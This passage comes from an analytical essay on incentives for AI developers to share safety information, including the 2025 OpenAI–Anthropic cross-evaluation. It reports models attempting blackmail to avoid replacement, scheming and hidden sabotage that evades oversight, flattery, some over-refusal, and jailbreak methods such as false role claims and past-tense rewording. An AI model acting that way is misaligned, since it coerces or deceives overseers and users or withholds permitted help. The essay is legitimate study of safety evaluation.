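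A disaster could change that, as Bhopal did for chemicals. The least careful company would then matter most. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on the poorest contributor. Helping careful companies does little for such a reputation while a careless company remains. Yue and Ingram are more optimistic about self-regulation, provided the industry can punish members and exclude companies. Their paper, *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, examines the New York Clearing House Association, an association of banks. The Forum can refuse a company membership, but an excluded developer's model can still cause an accident that damages every developer's reputation.

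### Sharing against outsiders: the distillation case

Members may also gain an advantage over companies outside the group, but a shared reputation reduces it. If the example includes a third developer, with the same 10% risk and the same costs, that is left out of the exchange, the two members still gain 3.2 each. The outsider gains 2.4 without doing anything, because the members now have fewer accidents that could hurt it. Membership therefore puts a company only 0.8 ahead. For a bigger advantage, members would have to share something whose benefits do not reach outsiders so easily.

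Information about distillation comes close to this. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum in April 2026 to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), instead describes the sharing as a plan the companies announced. FDD is a Washington national security research institute that takes a hard line on the issue.

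The accusations go back to January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI and Microsoft alleged soon afterwards that DeepSeek had taken material from ChatGPT. After DeepSeek updated R1 later in 2025, outside experts made a similar allegation about DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. OpenAI repeated its charge in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026, the same month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. A company can distill a competitor's model by asking it questions, without breaking into the competitor's systems.

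A company that looks only at its own traffic may have trouble spotting attempts to copy its models. Someone who wants to copy several models can spread questions over many accounts at several companies, so that no single account looks unusual. If the companies compare the patterns they have found, each has a better chance of recognizing the same operator. That would be a relational rent in nearly the original sense, because each company protects its own sales better by combining its records with those of others, and the copiers are excluded from the benefit by design. The gain remains even if all the leading American developers take part, because their advantage is over developers elsewhere.

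As FDD points out, many leading Chinese models are cheaper than their American competitors or free to run, so a developer may lose customers to one that its own model helped train. Sharing the evidence also causes the sender little embarrassment, since it exposes someone else's conduct and not a fault in the sender's own training. Writers at Fudan University in China say that OpenAI and Anthropic sought this cooperation despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

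The case is weaker evidence that the same companies will share their own safety incidents. Distillation is partly a safety problem, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have had a commercial reason to act anyway. FDD's account also mostly describes plans, so it shows a willingness to cooperate but not the results. Antitrust law may limit even this cooperation, because records of suspicious use can include customer data or information relevant to prices.

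The two collective gains also require different sharing policies. Members gain the greatest advantage over outsiders by keeping what they know within the group, but their shared reputation is safest if careless outsiders learn it too. A group that wanted both gains could keep its methods for detecting copiers private and share its warnings about dangerous faults with anyone able to fix them. The Forum's plan to share with non-members would be a step towards sharing those warnings.

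### Whether the theory is circular

Richard Priem and John Butler argued in 2001 that the resource-based view, as Barney had stated it in 1991, is true by definition. Barney had called a resource valuable if it lets a firm carry out strategies that make it more efficient or effective, and had said that a firm has a competitive advantage when it uses a value-creating strategy that its competitors are not using. Under these definitions, the claim that valuable, rare resources bring an advantage means little more than that a firm has an advantage when it can do something worthwhile that others cannot, so no observation could contradict it.

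Barney replied the same year that almost any theory of strategy sounds circular when restated broadly enough. He cared more about whether researchers could measure a resource separately from the advantage it was supposed to explain, and then test whether the two went together. He accepted that a resource's value depends on the market in which a firm competes, so judging it requires knowledge from outside the theory.

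The supplier survey supports his reply. Mesquita and colleagues asked about training and investment in one set of questions and about inventory and deliveries in another. The separation was imperfect, because the same manager answered both sets in most cases, but the evidence still went against their prediction about joint training. That could not have happened if the prediction were true by definition.

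Priem and Butler's objection still applies to AI developers because nobody has published separate measurements of the cause and the result. Citing several members' strong safeguards to show that the Forum's exchange is valuable would use the result as evidence of the cause, and would mean treating Google's weaker showing in FAR.AI's test as an exception. Calling governance effective only when the partners do well would be the same mistake. The supplier survey avoided it by using questions about whether the partners exchanged information, helped each other and divided gains fairly. A comparable test for AI could examine whether developers who receive a warning fix the flaw sooner than similar developers who do not.

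### Private profit and public safety

Another objection, which better measurement would not answer, is that the theory explains what companies gain, while the main reason to want safety information shared is the harm that incidents could do to everyone else. Suppose each incident in the example also costs the public 500. A warning that cuts the receiver's risk from 10% to 7% then saves the public an average of 15 a year, while the sender gains 0.2 after paying 1 to send it. If sending cost 2 instead, a company acting alone would lose 0.8 by sending the warning, so it would withhold it, even though the public would lose far more than the company saved.

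Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program as a response to the industry's poor public image. The program appears to have limited how much one company's accident hurt other companies' share prices, but earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that its members cut pollution no faster than non-members. Those studies measured pollution, not accidents, so they may have missed some harm that the program prevented. Still, an industry can protect its reputation without becoming safer at the same rate, and a sharing agreement between AI developers could do the same if it mainly provided reassurance.

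The objection limits what the resource-based view can explain, but the theory can still identify where profit is enough to make companies share and where it isn't. In the example, profit stops being enough once the cost of sending rises above 1.2. Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that if the firms that pay for training cannot keep enough of the benefit, their incentive falls towards zero and governments may have to provide the training. For AI safety information, a government could cover part of the cost of sharing or require companies to disclose some of what they know.

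A company might also care about public harm for its own sake. If it gave the public's losses even a tenth of the weight of its own, its gain from sending a warning would rise from 0.2 to 1.7, and it would keep sending warnings at much higher costs. The theory cannot predict that weight, and outsiders cannot easily observe it, which is a reason to want checks that do not depend on it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King's research summary for the Tuck School of Business, lists pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation among the features of effective programs, along with clear, impartial evaluation of whether members comply. The Forum's public descriptions of its agreement mention no outside evaluation of what its members send.

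## What leaks to a rival and when sharing still pays

The two invented developers each gained 3.2 a year from mutual sharing, but their only costs were staff time and legal review. Real developers would also face leakage, where commercially useful knowledge reaches a rival as a side effect of cooperation. How much leaks depends heavily on what they share. A prompt that defeats one safeguard reveals little, while access to an unreleased model could reveal a good part of what makes it worth buying.

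### What each kind of safety information reveals

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list five things a research partner can learn from a firm, and credit the list to Sidney Winter. The partner may get hints about the firm's strategy, including whether an idea works. It may find out how its performance compares with the firm's and which of the firm's employees are worth hiring away. It may also obtain written knowledge, such as designs and procedures, or absorb unwritten skills through close contact. Oxley and Sampson think firms can protect much of their written and unwritten knowledge with contracts and a careful division of work, but can hardly avoid giving away the other three.

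Their study covers electronics and telecommunications companies, so applying the list to safety information is inference. The table gives a rough ranking.

| What a developer shares | What a rival could learn | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or signs of an attack | That one safeguard has a gap | Low |
| A near miss in general terms | What can go wrong in a type of training | Low to moderate |
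| A full incident record | Where the model works, and with which tools and permissions | Moderate |
| Test scores for an unreleased model | How capable it is and how close to release | High until release, then low |
| A remedy with its training data | A method to copy | High |
| Access to an unreleased model | Its abilities, and outputs to train on | Highest |

Sharing an incident report reveals more than sharing a jailbreak because the report has to explain how the incident happened. A rival can do little with the news that Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges unless it also knows the model's task and which tools it could use. Those details show how Anthropic uses its own models. Reports of training faults have the same problem. When Anthropic disclosed its scoring-code error, it named the affected tasks, which gave competitors some idea of what it trains its models to do.

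The commercial value of an evaluation result depends mostly on timing. Before release, a rival can infer from a high score on a hacking test that a strong coding model is coming and that whatever the developer tried has worked. After release, anyone can test the model. A developer could therefore avoid most of the leakage by waiting until release to share the result, but a warning about a dangerous ability is most useful before other companies' models acquire it.

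Giving a rival access to a model leaks the most. In cross-testing, developers run their own safety tests on each other's models, so each may collect a large number of the other model's answers, which it could use for distillation. Many of these answers would be of little use, since a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent teaches a model nothing unusual. But a test for sabotage may involve long programming tasks, and a record of how a stronger model completes them is useful training material, particularly if it includes the model's written reasoning.

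Letting a rival test a model adds little risk when the model is already on sale, because the rival could collect answers as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic used public models in their 2025 exchange. For an unreleased model, the owner could run the rival's tests itself and return only the scores. The rival would then have no answers to train on, but it would have to trust the owner's scores and hand over its tests, which the owner could train on. The companies can avoid exchanging either answers or tests only if they both trust a third party to hold them.

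Information can also leak from the channel used to share it. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) describe a January 2003 dispute between a security company, Next Generation Software Services, and CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws. The company accused CERT of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and eventually cut ties.

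### Learning races and the benefits behind them

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine alliances in detail and concluded that some partners learn better than others. A firm that learns its partner's skills improves its position inside and outside the alliance. The alliance can then become a race to learn, because the partner that first learns what it came for needs the other less and can demand better terms or leave.

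Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, trace the race to two kinds of benefit. Khanna (1998) defines common benefits as those shared by all participants collectively, and private benefits as those that go to only some of them. If developers exchanged warnings, fewer accidents across the industry would be a common benefit. If one developer used a competitor's test results to plan its next product, that would be a private benefit. Kapmeier (2005), in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, likens private benefits to a hidden agenda. Khanna and his colleagues argue that competition inside an alliance is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to the common ones. They connect this to relative scope, or how much of a firm's business the alliance covers. A firm with a lot of business outside the alliance has many places to use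 what it learns there.

By that measure, a safety exchange between AI developers looks fragile, because it covers a small part of what they do and much of what they learn from it could be useful in the rest of their business. But a learning race requires that one company can finish learning and leave. New models bring new faults, so no company can learn everything its rivals know about safety and then walk away. The nine permitted uses in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement are in effect an attempt to rule out private benefits.

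Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objects that the framework's simple economic models leave it somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. In Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi's (2021) model, partners race in some cases but help each other in others, by making their own operations easier to observe or even by reducing their own ability to learn. A developer that kept its product engineers away from a rival's incident reports would be doing something similar, giving up a private benefit so that the rival risked less by being open.

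Lavie (2006), in *The competitive advantage of interconnected firms*, extends the resource-based view to include leakage. He separates the resources that partners agree to share from those they do not, and divides a firm's return into the return from its own resources, the shared return from the relationship, and leaks to and from its partner. A partner can gain from resources that nobody agreed to share, for example when an engineer reading a rival's incident log sees the name of an unannounced product.

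Lavie's categories fit the invented example. Suppose sending information also loses a company 1 a year through leakage. If both companies share, each gains 4.2 from the relationship (3 from the warnings it receives and 1.2 because the other company has fewer accidents), spends 1 on sending and loses 1 to its rival, for a net gain of 2.2. This figure excludes anything the company gains from its rival's leaks.

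### How rivals narrow an alliance

Firms that fear leakage can limit what they do together instead of refusing to cooperate. Manufacturing or marketing together exposes working habits that contracts protect poorly. Oxley and Sampson looked for such limits in 208 research alliances formed in 1996, all involving the electronics or telecommunications equipment industry. They called an alliance narrow if the partners only did research together, and broad if they also manufactured or marketed together. About 63% were narrow.

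Oxley and Sampson took headquarters in the same country as a sign that partners competed directly. These partners limited their alliances to research in about 71% of cases, compared with 52% for partners from different countries. Partners in the same industry also did so more often than others (71% against 62%), but only 28 alliances joined such firms, and the effect was at best weakly significant after Oxley and Sampson controlled for other factors. The contrast was sharpest among the 37 alliances that added only marketing to research. None of them joined firms from the same industry, whereas about six would have if such pairs had been as common there as among the research-only alliances.

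A firm's position in the industry also mattered. Oxley and Sampson used a magazine's list of 100 top technology companies to identify leaders. About 44% of alliances without a leader were broad, compared with 27% of those with one. Oxley and Sampson suggest that firms that are behind will risk exposing more if it helps them catch up.

A shared home country is a crude measure of rivalry, as Oxley and Sampson acknowledge, and domestic and foreign partners differ in many ways besides fear of leakage. Still, the pattern resembles what AI developers have done. The Forum's agreement has three categories and no joint product. If the comparison holds, the company with the most advanced model will usually want the narrowest agreement, even though its rivals may most need its warnings about new abilities.

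### Know-how trading between steel mills

Some competitors share valuable knowledge without a formal agreement. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He chose the four largest firms, six others at random, and Quanex, which interviewees had named as an exception to such sharing. Staff at the other ten all reported routinely trading proprietary production know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

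The firms kept no tally of what they shared, but they expected something in return. A manager at Chaparral, one of the firms, said it would not admit visitors from a mill that kept Chaparral's people out. Quanex, which made specialty steel, saw other specialty producers as its competitors and thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills. Von Hippel could not check what the managers told him about their trading, though their descriptions were detailed and very similar.

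Trading know-how carelessly could be expensive. For several years, one mill earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no other mill could roll, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

In von Hippel's explanation, R is what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR is the extra it earns while the rival lacks it. If two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, each earns R + ΔR. If they trade, each earns 2R, so trading benefits both when R is greater than ΔR. A firm that received its rival's know-how without sharing its own would earn 2R + ΔR, so both are tempted to cheat, but over many trades cooperation usually earns more.

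He argues that R is often greater because most know-how is useful but not vital, and a competent firm could develop it independently given time and money. When time runs short, ΔR rises. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they traded most know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached, and resumed once the contract was awarded. Von Hippel also mentions that rivals may benefit from widely sharing information about safety hazards, such as those of dioxin in the chemical industry.

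Google's reasoning-penalty fault, which a rival could have measured for itself, has the features of tradable know-how. Test scores before a launch seem less tradable, like know-how before an aerospace bid. A developer with several launches a year would often be close to one, so an exchange that stopped before every launch might rarely operate.

### Two models of sharing security information

Economists have also modeled the sharing of information about computer security, which is closer to AI safety than steelmaking is. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) considered two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. If one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other. They deliberately left out rivalry by assuming that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach.

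In one of their formulas, a firm's chance of a breach is 1 ÷ ((own spending + 1) × (help received + 1)). Suppose a breach costs 100. A firm on its own does best to spend 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If a rule makes both firms share three quarters of their efforts, each spends only 4 and receives help worth 3. Each firm's chance of a breach falls to 5% and its total expected cost to 9.

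Now suppose one firm stops sharing while the other continues. The firm that still shares receives no help, so it goes back to spending 9, and its total cost returns to 19. Three quarters of its higher spending now helps the firm that stopped, whose cost drops from 9 to about 6.2. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if each firm may choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares, so free-riding is enough to end the exchange even without leakage.

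They also show that sharing can leave firms slightly less secure. With another formula, a firm that receives help cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because its savings outweigh the added risk. An AI developer could likewise respond to a steady supply of warnings by testing less itself, and the public would then bear part of the added risk.

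As a remedy, they propose charging each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer, and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared as they should. A member that withheld a warning would then pay for the resulting damage. The scheme requires measuring those losses, which would be difficult when the damage is to a company's reputation.

Gal-Or and Ghose came to almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much of their security information to share, then set prices. Sharing has a leakage cost, because news of a breach may get out and drive customers away. It also makes the rival's product more attractive, since customers have more confidence in a company that learns from its competitor. The stronger demand leads the rival to raise its price, which lets the company that shared raise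 its own, so sharing pays by softening price competition.

If the leakage cost is simply *k* times the square of the fraction shared, their equations give

fraction shared = (*c* × *d* × *t*) ÷ (4 × *b* × *k*),

where *c* is how readily customers switch between the two products when prices change, *d* is how much a rival's sharing reassures them, *t* is the company's investment in security, and *b* is how sharply its sales fall when it raises its price. Greater leakage reduces sharing without ending it. Closer competitors share more, and companies that don't compete at all (*c* = 0) share nothing, because they have no price competition to soften. If a rival's sharing made customers less confident (a negative *d*), neither company would share.

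The models differ mainly in what a company gains by sharing information. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, it gains nothing, and its partner responds by spending less on security. Sharing in Gal-Or and Ghose's model means the company can charge a higher price, and its partner responds by investing and sharing more. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference to these effects on demand.

The free-riding model seems to fit an exchange as private as the Forum's better. Customers cannot see which company sent a warning, or whether any company did, so they have little reason to pay more for participants' products. They might give some credit for membership alone, but a company can be a member without sending anything. Even if Gal-Or and Ghose's result held, customers would pay for part of the cooperation through higher prices.

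### When repeated sharing survives leakage

Each invented developer loses 1 by sending and gets 1.2 back. Leakage adds a further loss, *L*, which for now counts only against the sender. Sending then has a net loss of *L* − 0.2, while receiving is still worth 3. If *L* is 1, the gains are as follows.

| Gain to a company, compared with no sharing at all | The other company shares | The other company does not share |
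|---|---|---|
| It shares | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| It does not share | 3.0 | 0 |

Each company now does better by withholding, so a modest leak has turned an exchange that selfish companies would join into a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that deal with each other year after year can escape the dilemma by sharing conditionally. Suppose each company shares until the other fails to, and then stops for good. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. A company that keeps sharing expects 2.2 every year, which is worth 2.2 × (1 + *w* + *w*² + …), or 2.2 ÷ (1 − *w*). If it withholds, it gets 3 this year and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 2.2 ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ 3, so *w* must be at least 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27.

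For other amounts of leakage above 0.2, the same steps give

*w* ≥ (*L* − 0.2) ÷ 3.

The patience threshold is the net cost of sending divided by the value of receiving, which in von Hippel's terms would be ΔR ÷ R. A leakage cost of 2.5 raises the threshold to about 0.77. If the leakage cost is above 3.2, no amount of patience is enough because mutual sharing loses money. If it is below 0.2, the companies need no threat to keep sharing, which is a reason to start an exchange with jailbreaks and add test access later.

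The weight *w* combines a company's patience with the chance that the exchange will still exist. A company that discounts next year's money by 10% and gives the exchange an even chance of surviving the year has a *w* of 0.45. It would share if leakage cost it 1 but not if leakage cost it 2.5.

The formula assumes that each company notices at once when the other stops sharing, but an AI developer that has found nothing looks much like one that is keeping quiet. If a company can withhold for two years before its rival notices, it collects 3 in both years, and the thresholds rise from 0.27 to 0.52 and from 0.77 to 0.88.

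It also leaves out what a company gains from its rival's leaks. If each company gained exactly what the other lost, equal leaks would cancel out when both shared, and the thresholds would fall to 0.20 and 0.42. A company with a clear technical lead would benefit less, because it would give away more than it learned.

Leakage also probably changes from year to year. The aerospace engineers paused sharing when leakage temporarily rose, apparently without ending the relationship. An agreement between AI developers could similarly allow a company to withhold test scores until release, though it would need an exception for dangerous findings.

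Finally, the value of 3 assumes that the receiver can use warnings to lower its risk of an incident. If both companies lowered their risk by only half as much, receiving would be worth 1.5, and the sender's return from the other company's fewer accidents would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. With a leakage cost of 1, the threshold would then rise from 0.27 to 0.93.

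## Whether the receiving developer can use what it gets

In the invented example, if each company can use only a fraction, *a*, of what it receives, mutual sharing is worth 4.2*a* per year to each before costs. With sending and leakage each costing 1, the net gain is 4.2*a* − 2, which is positive only when *a* is above about 0.48. Below that level, the companies would do better not to share, however much they trusted each other.

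### What a firm must already know

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, they cite a study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much better than students new to programming, partly because they had a better grasp of the underlying concepts.

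Firms gain much of this prior knowledge from their own research, so a firm that cuts its research gets worse at using other people's. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, a firm that received help cut its own security spending and was still better off. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that the help would become less useful after such a cut. In the extreme case, which they call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information about it, because it fails to notice which developments matter and catching up becomes more expensive. An AI developer that closed its own deception-testing team and relied on rivals' results would run this risk.

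Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because they must also understand the firm's needs, procedures and routines, much of which they can learn only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff.

A firm can also understand a warning and still do nothing with it. *Absorptive capacity, learning, and performance in international joint ventures* proposes that trust and similarity help a joint venture understand what a foreign parent company knows, that its learning structures help it take that knowledge in, and that its strategy and training help it apply the knowledge. Google's weak result in FAR.AI's jailbreak test could reflect a failure at any of these steps, or Google may not have received a useful warning.

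### Why close rivals make good receivers

Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin argued in 1998 that absorptive capacity depends on the pair of firms, so a company may learn easily from one partner and hardly at all from another. They tested this on research alliances in which pharmaceutical companies learned from biotechnology firms. They measured how alike the two firms were in their basic scientific knowledge, their research communities, the formality of their lower management, the centralization of their research and the way they paid staff. Pharmaceutical companies learned more from biotechnology firms that resembled them in these ways, and the similarities explained learning better than the pharmaceutical companies' research spending, the usual measure of absorptive capacity.

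Later evidence is less favorable. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* (Schildt, Keil and Maula, 2012) measured learning by how often alliance partners' patents cited each other. Technological similarity increased learning only modestly, and learning rose and then fell over time. But patents cover only inventions that a firm chose to write down and protect, so this measure would leave out much of what partners learn by working together.

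The leading AI developers are alike in most of the ways that Lane and Lubatkin measured, or at least they share a basic science and a research community. A warning from Anthropic about a training fault should therefore make more sense to OpenAI than to a bank that only uses AI. But OpenAI can also do the most commercial damage to Anthropic with any information that leaks.

To compare these two effects using the invented numbers, suppose a close rival can use 80% of a warning's value and causes a leakage cost of 1.5, while a more distant company can use 40% and causes a leakage cost of 0.2. If the same figures apply in both directions, sharing with the close rival gains each company about 0.9 a year (4.2 × 0.8 − 1 − 1.5), and sharing with the distant company gains each about 0.5. The close rival is the better partner until its leakage cost reaches about 1.9.

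Two developers can also be too similar. Cohen and Levinthal recommend a mix of closely related knowledge, which makes new information easy to take in, and more varied knowledge, which makes that information useful. Developers with identical tests would easily understand each other's results but learn little from them.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

The clearest public evidence on whether AI developers can use each other's safety work comes from the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The companies published their findings simultaneously in late August, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported.

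Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) does not list these safeguards. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public programming interface (API) and usually left their reasoning on. The table gives its main results, with its own models for comparison.

| OpenAI's test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
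| Password protection | Keep a secret contained in its instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had a perfect score |
| Conflicting instructions | Keep to its instructions while a user pushes against them | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| StrongREJECT | Resist 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
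| Math tutor | Guide a student without giving the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did very well; Opus 4 with reasoning did much worse than Sonnet 4 |
| Facts without web access | Answer correctly or admit uncertainty | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming | Complete 13 simulated tasks that tempt it to break a rule or lie | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse |

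OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times. In one, the model could get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and the test checked whether it broke the promise. Average scheming rates stayed below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

Anthropic concentrated on how models behave in long, strange conversations. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three methods. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, and researchers hand-built fictional situations in which a model might choose to do harm. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, at about 100 turns per audit.

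In these tests o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model sometimes flattered users, and some, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, endorsed a simulated user's delusions. All of them would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

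Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out hidden sabotage while doing an ordinary task. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for that difference, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage. A rival that received only the raw success rates would have misjudged which model was unusually good at evading oversight.

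In these accounts, neither company attributed a specific change in a model to the other's tests. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, but credited them to its own research, including a new training method for handling risky requests. It did find Anthropic's less familiar scenarios useful, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, and said the exercise led it to re-examine some of its own tests. According to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had helped it understand the limits of its models, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools.

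In cross-testing, the company that tests another's model also learns, because an unfamiliar model exposes weaknesses in its tests. This is Anthropic's second benefit, and it is missing from the invented example, where a company gains directly only from what it receives. It makes cross-testing more attractive than sending a written warning, though cross-testing also carries more risk of leakage.

### Running tests on an unfamiliar model

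Both companies had trouble telling a model's faults from faults in the test. OpenAI used an automatic grader to score the StrongREJECT answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on the Claude models, usually when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide a wish to exclude families and disabled people. Opus 4 answered with advice on screening tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure.

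Unlike the Claude models, OpenAI's models also accept a developer message, a separate channel for instructions. With the tutoring rules in the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left those results out of the main comparison for fairness, so it tested its own models there in a weaker setup than many customers would use.

Anthropic also had problems using its tools to test OpenAI's models. Most of its tests departed from OpenAI's recommended practice by passing actions and results to the model as plain text, and this may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required Anthropic to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not let outside users do. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, so Claude's biases may have affected the results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic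 could not test another OpenAI model, o3-pro, with its tools.

A separate Anthropic study that year shows how large such problems can be. In a simulation where an AI agent could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, Anthropic measured blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 80% for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1. iAfrica reported that Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misunderstood the prompts. In an adjusted version, o3's rate was 9%. A model may look safe or dangerous only because it misunderstood the scenario, and its own developer is the company most likely to notice.

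### What a score needs to carry with it

A score from one developer may mean little to another without details of how the first developer produced it. One important detail is how that developer combined the results of separate attempts into a score. For StrongREJECT, OpenAI reported how well each model resisted the most harmful tenth of attempts. If a model fully resists 18 of 20 attempts and gives in completely to the other two, its average score is 90%, but its score on the most harmful tenth is zero.

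The number of attempts matters as much. VentureBeat's comparison of the two companies' testing methods gives a 6% success rate for single attempts to get harmful text from OpenAI's o1 model. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.94¹⁰) and about a 92% chance in 40. A rival that reported results after 40 attempts would look far more careless, even if its model were equally resistant to attack.

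Even a simple error rate can mislead. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 45 wrong, while another answers 30 and gets 15 wrong. The second makes a third as many errors but also gives a third as many correct answers, and both are right half the time when they answer. OpenAI found roughly this pattern on one of its factual tests, where the two Claude models refused much more often than o3 but had similar ratios of correct to incorrect answers.

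Developers also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. OpenAI, for example, uses an automatic grader to check whether answers break its own policy. Researchers working with Anthropic tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles, and the models responded very differently in many cases. Some apparent failures in a rival's model may therefore reflect the rival's deliberate choices.

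Safeguards have made comparison harder since 2025. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they affected outside evaluations of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. When the safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log but not in the answer. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, and evaluators had to decide whether to score it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. A score could therefore reflect the performance of one model, a mixture of two, or the strictness of a filter.

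A score should therefore come with the exact model version, its instructions and tools, whether reasoning was on, which safeguards were active, the number of attempts, and a sample of graded answers. Most of this is easy to write down. The graded answers may be the most useful, because they let the receiving developer apply its own policy and find errors like those OpenAI found by hand.

An incident report needs the same details about the model, plus what task it was performing, what permissions it had, who noticed the problem and whether anyone could reproduce it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria mainly help policymakers compare harms across industries and countries. An engineer at a rival developer needs to know whether the same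 thing could happen in their own company's model, and a framework designed for comparing harms may not provide that information. A format that made reports more useful to that engineer would also increase leakage.

### Whether attacks carry over between models

A warning about a jailbreak is useful to a rival only if a similar attack works on the rival's model. The 2025 exercise gives some evidence about whether attacks transfer, because OpenAI developed many of its attacks against its own models before running them on Claude.

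Attacks that human testers had tuned by trial and error seem to have carried over poorly to other models. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations its testers had found while working with particular OpenAI models. The Claude models resisted them slightly better than o3 did, as OpenAI expected. This does not show that Claude was safer. Suppose two equally weak models each fall for 5% of 1,000 prompts, with no connection between the two sets. If testers keep only the 50 prompts that defeat the first model, about two or three of them will defeat the second, which will therefore look much safer. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own more recent audits, whose scenarios often include details tailored to the models its researchers were working with.

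Attacks based on ordinary persuasion carried over much better. In the most effective prompt in the math tutor test, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching. This defeated all but one of the seven models, and several other believable role changes defeated at least five. Rewriting a harmful request as a question about the past often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though o3 resisted it better. It was also the most effective StrongREJECT technique against both Claude models.

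OpenAI's scheming tests also worked on the other company's models. OpenAI had developed almost all of them against its own smaller reasoning models, but found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models. A scenario that gives a model an incentive to lie is probably easier for a rival to reuse than a prompt refined against one model's defenses.

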